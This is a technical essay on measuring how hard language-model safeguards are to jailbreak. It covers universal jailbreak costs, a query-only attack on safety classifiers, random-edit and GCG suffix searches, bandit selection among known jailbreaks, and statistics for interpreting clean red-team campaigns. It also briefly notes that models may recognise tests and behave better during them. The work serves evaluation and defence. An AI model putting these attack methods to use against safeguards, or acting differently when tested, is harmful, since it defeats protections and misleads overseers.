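The defenses that leading companies deploy are often harder to break. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the first model's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. Breaking the second model's protections took more than seven hours and a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI had found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

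Protection also varied within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies says experts needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies concentrate their filters on the most dangerous subjects, so random edits may fail there but still work on other subjects. A single average hit rate for the model would hide this difference. Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and it excludes the years the experts had spent learning what works.

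Anthropic counted queries as well as hours. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people look for attacks that could get the protected model to answer at least six of eight dangerous questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Protection | Queries | Attacks found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1 in 53,000 |
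| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 in 113,000 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 1 in 114,000 |

Each find is a reusable method that someone developed over many queries, so these rates don't measure how often a single request succeeds. The improvement from the first row to the second may be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four finds on average, but two or fewer about one time in five.

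Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did so on the second system, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found such an attack on the third system, but experts using automated tools outside the program did. In more than 1,700 hours of testing a later version of the system, nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

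The random and expert combinations in the *AI Security Leaderboard* provide the clearest figures for random search against commercial safeguards. The leaderboard counts an attack as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one dangerous subject.

| Target | Universal attacks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal attacks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
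|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

An expert combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert chose every combination in advance, so this gain came from experience rather than from the target's responses. Random combinations would be a cheaper way to find universal ones only if the expert's time made each expert combination cost more than 12 times as much as a random one on Grok, or 26 times as much on Gemini. The leaderboard's cost estimates don't include that time.

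Neither set produced a universal attack on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but CybersecAsia reported in 2026 that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within hours. The two teams may have tested different subjects or versions, though the contrast fits a warning from the leaderboard's researchers. They left out attacks that learn from the target's answers because those cost more, and they note that such attacks can work especially well where fixed ones stop succeeding.

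### Limits on the number of attempts

A filter that blocks every prompt and reveals nothing else also gives a guided attack no signal about which prompts came closer to working. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated attack that overcame this problem using only the filter's decision to block or allow each input. It succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries and against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 after about 800,000. Randomly generated text placed before the harmful question failed completely, even against basic classifiers.

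Zhang and colleagues found that variation helps against a classifier, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. But they tested different classifiers and judged success over many requests, while AISI was looking for one piece of text that would work on unseen questions. Random attempts may find isolated mistakes in a filter long before they find a universal jailbreak.

The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, far less than the months of research needed to develop the attack. But AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. If a provider closed each ordinary account after 1,000 queries and a replacement cost $10, the attack on Anthropic's system would need 660 accounts, which would cost $6,600, or 20 times as much as the queries.

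AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. This should also work against random edits, since hundreds of versions of the same request are easy to notice when viewed together. An evaluator with an exempt account can estimate the effect by recording when the provider would have closed an ordinary account and adding the cost of replacing it to each attack's total.

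## What a search that finds nothing shows

An evaluator may spend the whole budget on a well-protected model without finding a failure. If the attempts were random, this result puts a numerical upper limit on the failure rate, but only for inputs like the ones tested. If the attack was optimized, the result means little unless the same attack would have succeeded on an unsafe model. Evaluators often use the word "coverage" to describe both results, though it has several meanings.

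### What "coverage" can mean

Software testers usually use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's code that their tests ran, and some researchers similarly measure the share of a neural network's neurons that their tests activated. Someone working from a benchmark may mean the share of its requests on which an attack succeeded within N attempts (ASR@N). A statistician may mean the share of all possible inputs that the tests sampled.

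| What the evaluator counts | What 100% would mean | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code run or neurons activated | Every part was active in at least one test | Failures that need a combination of activity no test produced |
| Benchmark requests broken within N attempts | The attack broke every request on the list | How the model handles requests that aren't on the list |
| Possible inputs sampled | The tests included every input | Other answers the model might give to the same inputs |

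If every input counts equally, the share of inputs sampled is always close to zero. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a million attempts cover one in 10⁹⁴ of them. The measure becomes useful when the evaluator weights each input by how likely people are to send it, because a modest sample can then represent most of what they send.

### Activated neurons and failures

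Most of a network takes part in computing every answer, and a failure depends on how the neurons' outputs combine. A neuron that no test activates is therefore not a definite gap in the testing, unlike a line of code that no test runs.

Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage, which hardly varies between inputs to a network. The tester sets a threshold t and calculates

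neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

On three small networks that read handwritten digits, 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all neurons, and notes that some failures were still undiscovered. Coverage can also depend heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

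In their main experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage helps find failures. They modified two gradient attacks to reward activating more neurons, and produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that classify pictures or steer cars. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with successful attacks in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 33. They conclude that testers shouldn't make coverage their goal, but not that the measure is useless.

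Earlier studies had reported that tests with high coverage found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this to the search for adversarial inputs that produced the tests. Inputs that fool a network are spread throughout the space that coverage measures divide into cells, so filling more cells doesn't help a tester find them.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran a more careful test on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 altered inputs that it still handled correctly or 5,000 that it got wrong. Both additions raised coverage, but the inputs that caused errors raised it only about 0.3 percentage points more on average. On BERT, the correct inputs alone had already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold.

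Most measures of neuron coverage fell, as expected, when Ren and colleagues replaced a varied set of inputs with many near-copies of a few. An evaluator could therefore use coverage to detect a repetitive set of tests, but not to argue that a model is safe.

Newer measures have problems too. NLC, a leading one, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't know how much remains to be covered.

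Activation patterns may still help detect attacks. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts activate neurons differently, and proposed using the difference to catch attacks as they happen. Detection only requires telling the two kinds of prompt apart, so it doesn't depend on a claim of coverage, which would have to account for prompts nobody tried.

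### The rule of three

A series of random attempts that finds no failures supports a more useful claim. Suppose each attempt independently has the same probability p of making the model's safety measures fail.

1. The probability that n attempts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. A clean run is still reasonably likely if p is small. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
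3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% describes the test, since a model with a failure rate of 3/n or more would pass it at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a particular model is safe, which also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

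If 10,000 attempts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 requests. A million requests of the same kind in deployment could still produce about 300 failures.

| Clean attempts | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 520 (the number in AdvBench's list, by Kaur's count) | 0.57% | 5,700 |
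| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a million requests, the evaluator would need three million clean attempts. For a 95% chance that a million requests produce no failures at all, the failure rate has to be about one in 20 million, and confirming that takes roughly 58 million clean attempts.

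If the judge catches only a share t of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(t × n). The MLCommons panel described earlier missed 16.4% of hazardous answers, so with that panel, 10,000 attempts with no failures found would give a limit of 0.036% instead of 0.03%. This correction assumes the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind of harmful answer, more attempts won't reveal that kind.

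Dependence between attempts usually matters more. Suppose the 10,000 attempts consist of 100 random edits of each of 100 requests. Edits of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 10,000 separate requests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 attempts are worth about 917, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation. A clean run also gives the evaluator no way to estimate ρ, since every result is the same.

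It is safer to treat each request as one trial. If none of 100 randomly chosen requests broke within 100 edits, then by the rule of three, at most about 3% of similar requests would break within 100 edits. This bound doesn't depend on how the edits to one request are related.

### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three also requires the tested inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs people will send. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) state this condition for software in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*. Random tests support claims about reliability in use if they follow the program's "operational profile", the mix of inputs it will receive.

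Let w be the share of deployed requests that belong to kinds the evaluator never tested, and let r be their failure rate. The failure rate in use is then

(1 − w) × p + w × r.

A test that finds no failures limits only p, the failure rate for the kinds of attempts it sampled. If one deployed request in 1,000 uses a disguise that the test left out, and the disguise works half of the time, a million requests would include about 500 failures from that disguise alone. This exceeds the upper limit of 300 failures per million that the rule of three gives after 10,000 attempts without a failure.

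Random typos rarely match real use. Ordinary users make a few mistakes but don't scramble most of their words and capitalize letters at random. Attackers choose their wording deliberately and change it after a refusal. The underlying requests usually come from a benchmark, which may not resemble real traffic. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

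The earlier tests of the SAGE defense by Zhang and colleagues show how large the error can be. None of the 10,000 attempts with random edits on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded, which gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the success rate if the attempts were independent. The fixed template's success rate was 60 times that limit. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to random edits.

### Failures seen only once

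The rule of three applies when nothing has failed. When a search has found some failures, an evaluator may want to know how likely the next attempt is to reveal a new kind. Good-Turing estimation, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine, answers this with one division:

chance that the next attempt shows a new type ≈ f₁ / n,

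where f₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once in n attempts.

To see why, we can set aside one of the n attempts at random. Its type is missing from the others only if that type appeared once, which is true of f₁ of the n attempts. The chance that this attempt adds a new type is therefore f₁/n, and the next attempt has nearly the same chance.

Suppose 10,000 random attempts on a language model produce 60 failures of nine types, and four of those types appear only once. The estimated chance that another attempt produces a new type is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. In a million similar requests, about 400 answers would show types of failure that the test never found.

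If nothing has failed, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is falsely reassuring. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem in fuzzing by counting each path that inputs take through a program as a type, whether or not the program crashes. A new kind of crash would also count as a new type. The chance of discovering a new type is therefore an upper limit on what Böhme calls the residual risk, the chance of discovering a crash.

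The main example is a run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. It produced no crashes.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Estimated chance of a new path | Inputs needed for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 1.3 million |

Between the first and second readings, the estimated rate of discovery fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. AFL's display showed the time since it last found a new path, which dropped from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, so a tester who relied on that figure would have thought the search was speeding up.

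The rule of three would give a tighter upper limit on the crash rate. With no crashes in 124.8 million inputs, it limits the rate to about 0.024 per million, roughly a thirtieth of the Good-Turing estimate. Good-Turing estimation is more useful for deciding whether a search is still discovering anything. Both methods assume independent inputs, and AFL's aren't, so both figures are less reliable than they look.

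The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. In software, one input can run many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 100 runs leave 1,021 pieces of code that only one run has reached. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this reduced the median error by four-fifths.

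Red-teamers have to define the types themselves, since a language model's answers have no equivalent of a program path. If each wording counted as a type, nearly every answer would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. Grouping failures by the weakness that caused them is more useful, but two evaluators may group them differently and get different estimates from the same answers.

### Why guided search biases the estimate

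Good-Turing estimation assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution. Random edits of a fixed list of requests can satisfy this assumption, but a guided search violates it by using earlier results to choose later inputs. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues call the resulting error adaptive bias in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*.

The bias arises in the program that checks four bytes one after another, if it crashes once all four are correct. While the fuzzer is looking for the first three, no single change can crash the program. Once it has found them, each try at the last byte has a 1 in 256 chance of causing a crash. The crash-free attempts from the early stages therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk in the last stage.

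In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for undirected fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. A tester who trusts them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Liyanage and colleagues reduce the bias by dividing a guided campaign into many short stretches, during each of which the search changes little, and shuffling the results within each stretch as if they came from random testing. They then extend the trend across stretches to forecast how quickly the fuzzer will reach new code. On four of five programs, their forecasts had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method.

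Another proposal is to wait until the number of types seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback makes little difference by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing guided fuzzers with random ones, which have no adaptive bias. They note that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a campaign.

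### What a clean optimized search shows

An optimized attack that made 10,000 attempts without success doesn't support an upper limit of 3/10,000 on the failure rate, because each attempt depended on earlier ones. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

One trial can still be strong evidence if the attack distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure when the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it does so when the model is acceptably safe. After n independent campaigns that find nothing, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

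Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

A value near 1 means the clean result should barely change anyone's mind. The table starts from even odds and compares two attacks from Kaur's illustrations, both of which find failures in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models.

| Success on unsafe models, q₁ | Success on safe models, q₀ | Chance the model is unsafe after one clean campaign | After five clean campaigns |
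|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 12% |

An attack could have the rates in the second row if its judge often counted harmless answers as failures. Five clean campaigns with that attack are weaker evidence than one clean campaign with the other attack, although both have the same success rate on unsafe models. A published success rate therefore isn't enough to interpret a clean result.

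The formula also applies to single prompts from a fixed list. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of them and a safe one on 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by only 0.77. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to match one clean campaign from the first row. An optimized attack can therefore give much stronger evidence of safety than random attempts, if its rates are known.

To measure q₁, Kaur recommends running the same attack on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. The fixed prompt that Nasr and colleagues tested would have failed this check, because it never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

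A model with no safety training is a poor control because almost any attack will succeed on it, which doesn't show that the attack would find a rare weakness in a well-trained model. A better control would be a model with a known weakness about as hard to find as the one the evaluator fears. Even then, the measured q₁ would be too high if the real target recognizes tests and behaves better during them. The other rate, q₀, is even harder to measure because it requires a model that the evaluator already knows is safe.

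### Forecasting a failure before it appears

An evaluator can learn more from attempts that produce no failure by measuring how close each one came. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behavior. A query that draws a refusal might have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in 100, and the difference matters when a company serves millions of requests.

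The forecasts of ASR@N described earlier concern how many requests will break, whereas this method forecasts how dangerous the worst query will be. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator draws a few hundred or a thousand queries at random and measures each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. The program converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. It fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
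4. It extends the line to the rarer queries expected in a larger sample.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of about one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. If the evaluator had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 tested queries, none of them would have been likely to produce a failure.

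In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. It wrote each query independently, so the search was undirected. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

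Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one particular harmful text, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers. But a model can convey the same information in many different wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a revealing keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but sampling that many answers takes far more computation.

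The method's main limitation, like that of the rule of three, is that it assumes the deployed queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, so a forecast for billions of requests from a thousand queries would go well beyond their evidence.

They contrast their method with optimizing prompts to find rare behaviors. An optimizer can find a failure so unusual that no user would trigger it, which makes the model look more dangerous in use than it is. It can also miss common failures by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck before it reaches the best prompt. Random queries that resemble real use avoid the first error, but they can miss rare failures that an optimizer can find.

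## Dividing an evaluation budget between random and guided attempts

Random attempts and optimized attacks miss different failures, so most evaluators will want to use both. Random attempts break the easy requests first, and after that each attempt finds less. An evaluator can therefore start with random attempts and change to a guided attack when it offers more new failures for the same cost:

1. Make the same small number of random attempts on every request, stopping on each request once it breaks.
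2. Estimate the average hit rate of the requests that are still unbroken.
3. Run the guided attack on a few of the unbroken requests, and divide the share it breaks by the cost of a run.
4. Spend the next part of the budget on whichever method has the higher expected return per unit of cost, then update both estimates.

The third step uses only unbroken requests because they may also be harder for the guided attack. If so, the attack's success rate on the whole list would overstate its usefulness at this point.

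### When to switch

Böhme and Paul worked out this strategy for software. Their mixed tester starts with random tests and records the time whenever one reaches a new group of inputs. It fits an exponential curve to those times to predict the wait for the next discovery. Each systematic test reaches a new group but takes c units of time, so the mixed tester switches to systematic testing when the predicted wait exceeds c.

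If there are k groups of equal size and random testing has reached j of them, the next random test finds a new one with probability (k − j)/k. The expected wait is k/(k − j), which exceeds c once

j > k × (1 − 1/c).

With 1,000 groups and c = 5, the switch comes after 800 groups. Random testing needs about 1,600 units to reach those 800, and systematic testing needs 1,000 more for the remaining 200. The total is about 2,600 units, compared with 5,000 for systematic testing alone and about 7,500 for random testing alone.

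On average, the mixed tester is never slower than either method alone. Every discovery leaves less for random testing to find, so its expected wait only grows, and the mixed tester always uses the method with the shorter expected wait. The proof assumes that c is known and constant and that switching takes no time. In simulations, Böhme and Paul used a cruder rule, switching after c² units without a discovery. The mixed tester still matched or beat both methods, except that it fell slightly behind the better one for a period when a few groups were huge and most were tiny.

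In red-teaming, a discovery is a newly broken request, and a guided run can fail to produce one. Suppose a random attempt uses one unit of the budget, a guided run uses c units, and guided runs succeed on a share q of the unbroken requests. If p is the average hit rate of random attempts on those requests, the evaluator should switch to guided runs when p < q / c. This is the same cost inequality, applied only to the unbroken requests.

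The difficulty is estimating p for requests that have never failed. If hit rates across the list follow a Beta distribution, a request that has survived n attempts has an expected hit rate of

α / (α + β + n).

The switch should therefore come after about αc/q − α − β attempts per request.

### A worked example

An evaluator has 100 requests and a budget of 10,000 units, where one unit covers a random attempt and its judging. The first 20 attempts on each request suggest that hit rates follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, for an average of 5%. A guided run uses 100 units and succeeds on half of the requests that random attempts have failed to break. A second guided run on the same request succeeds only one time in ten.

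The switch comes after 0.5 × 100 / 0.5 − 10 = 90 attempts per request. The counts in the table are expected values, so some are fractions.

| Stage | Requests tried | Units spent | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempts 1 to 90 | 100 | 4,250 | 69.5 |
| One guided run each | 30.5 | 3,050 | 15.3 |
| Random attempts 91 to 345 | 15.3 | 2,700 | 7.2 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 92 |

The evaluator goes back to random attempts in the last stage because a second guided run would break only 0.1% of requests per unit. Random attempts still break 0.5% per unit at the start of that stage and 0.14% at the end.

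Random attempts alone would break 84 requests with the same budget. Guided runs alone would use up that budget after one run per request. They would break 50 requests if half of all runs succeeded, and no more than 85 even if they succeeded on every request broken in the first stage.

The exact switching point matters less than one might expect from the formula. If five of ten guided trial runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which puts the switch anywhere from about 50 to 260 attempts. But if the true rate is 50%, switching at 50 or 250 attempts instead of 90 reduces the number of broken requests by at most about one, since every request still unbroken at the switch gets a guided run either way. The timing would matter more if the budget were too small to cover all of those runs.

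Two of the example's assumptions matter more. The first is that a request's resistance to the guided attack is unrelated to its resistance to random edits. If the same requests resist both, the last stage will find little and the total will be closer to 85. The second is that the judge makes no mistakes. By the end, random attempts succeed 0.14% of the time, so a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would be wrong about four of every ten answers it flags. An evaluator has to read the flagged answers at that stage or stop sooner.

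### The returns from a larger random campaign

An evaluator with more money could extend the random stage. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what software testers gain by running fuzzers on more machines. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same known bugs in half the time. But finding a constant number of additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If 100 times as many machines find five more bugs, finding another five after that will take 100 times as many again.

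The first result follows largely from the method. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording ordinary campaigns and dividing every time stamp by the number of machines, as if the machines shared their discoveries instantly. A six-hour campaign therefore takes less than a minute on 512 simulated machines. The second result is a real finding about how discoveries slow down.

As with the power laws for broken requests, n inputs find most of the bugs that a single input has more than a 1/n chance of triggering, and few of the rarer ones. If these probabilities are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in inputs finds the same number of new bugs. An even spread means that as many bugs have probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The pattern doesn't hold if all the bugs are equally likely, because a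 moderately larger campaign would then find nearly all of them.

Random attacks on language models can show the same pattern. In the original Best-of-N tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, each tenfold increase in attempts between 100 and 10,000 broke roughly another 20% of the requests. Such steady gains can't continue for long on a fixed list, because the attack runs out of requests to break. On GPT-4o mini, where the success rate started at 64%, the gains were already shrinking.

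This suggests using large random campaigns mainly to recheck known weaknesses, for example after retraining, and changing the type of attack to find new ones. Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk similarly argued that, for software, better mutations and feedback can reduce the resources needed for each discovery by orders of magnitude, whereas adding machines can't.

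The most important part of the analogy with software fuzzing is untested, because nobody has measured how the number of distinct weaknesses found in a language model grows over a very long random campaign. The law for software concerns distinct bugs, but the red-teaming studies count broken requests. A fuzzer's crashes are real failures, whereas a judge's false alarms keep accumulating and could look like a steady supply of new failures.

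Both fuzzers also used coverage feedback, although the mathematical explanation assumes blind testing. Feedback affects how well fuzzers run in parallel. In a small experiment, 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 blind ones. Random attempts on a language model don't depend on each other's results, so an evaluator can run thousands at once without making them less effective. That saves time but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

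### Dividing the guided part of the budget

One way to use the guided share is to learn which known attacks work on the target. Shukla and colleagues did this with bandit algorithms, which beat uniformly random choice among 70 known jailbreaks. When the attacker could try five different jailbreaks per request, drawn according to what the algorithm had learned, the average success rate reached 97%. Most of the benefit came from the practice phase, since continuing to learn during the test added only 5 or 6 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most.

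A simpler plan is to try all 70 jailbreaks on about 129 practice requests, which takes as many calls as the bandit's practice phase, and then use the best one. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests can mislead this method. They constructed an order in which it chose a jailbreak that succeeded only 5.1% of the time on the test requests, while a bandit algorithm reached 67.2%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by shuffling the requests first. With 129 randomly chosen requests, the standard error of each success rate is at most about 4 percentage points, so a very poor choice is unlikely.

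Neither plan accounts for differences in cost between jailbreaks, which Shukla and colleagues leave to future work. An evaluator could rank them by successes per unit of cost instead of successes alone.

The other option is to change how long each optimization runs. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided GCG's usual 500 steps among many short runs. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each and kept the best result. Each suffix had to work on many requests, so they optimized it on 20 and tested it on 200.

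| Search | Success on the model used to build the suffix | Average on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 500 steps | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| Short runs, new selection rule for the four suffixes to continue | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Short runs, new selection rule for the final suffix | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Short runs, new selection rule at both points | 78.7% | 69.7% |

The new rule selects a suffix by how many of the 20 requests it handles well and how badly it does on the hardest ones, whereas the usual rule uses only the average loss. A large part of the gain therefore comes from better selection rather than breadth. Every run also follows a gradient, so the result supports restarting a guided attack, not replacing it with random edits. This agrees with Beyer and colleagues' finding that GCG does better when less of the budget goes to optimization and more to sampling answers, so a single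 long run is often a poor use of a budget for guided attacks.

### What to report

A mixed campaign is harder to interpret than a purely random one, because the evaluator's choices affect which requests get which attack. Five pieces of information let a reader judge the result, and the table lists them for the worked example.

| Information | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| Attempts per request | Up to 345 random attempts and one guided run |
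| The whole success curve | Random attempts break 31% of requests after 10 attempts and 69.5% after 90, with every point in between |
| Unit of cost | One random attempt with judging, and 100 such units for a guided run |
| Judge error | False alarms and missed failures, measured separately for each attack |
| Random baseline | 84 requests broken for the same 10,000 units |

In a real campaign, the evaluator can't estimate the random baseline from the mixed results, because after the switch to guided attempts, requests that the guided attack breaks get no further random attempts. One solution is to set aside a random fifth of the requests and use only random attempts on them. This also provides the independent attempts required for the rule of three if no failures occur. The evaluator also needs separate figures for judge error, because it can change the ranking of attacks. In *Measuring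 the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the ranking changed when a panel rechecked every apparent success.

Developers publish some of this in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

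Reporting the number of attempts is a clear improvement on reporting a single success rate. If every case had a hit rate of 17.8%, ten independent attempts would break 86% of them. The attack broke a smaller share in 200 attempts, so some cases must be much harder than others. But the rates at 1 and 200 attempts don't determine the curve between them. The attack might have stopped making progress after 20 attempts, or it might still have been breaking new cases at the 200th. A longer campaign would be worthwhile only if it was still breaking new cases. Rates at 10 and 100 attempts would help to distinguish the two possibilities. The breakdown also doesn't show what resources each attempt required or how many cases random changes would have broken in 200 attempts.

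Later system cards still cover prompt injection, including the one for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to the summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed "similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection test in the card. That comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't help them estimate the risk from a persistent attacker.
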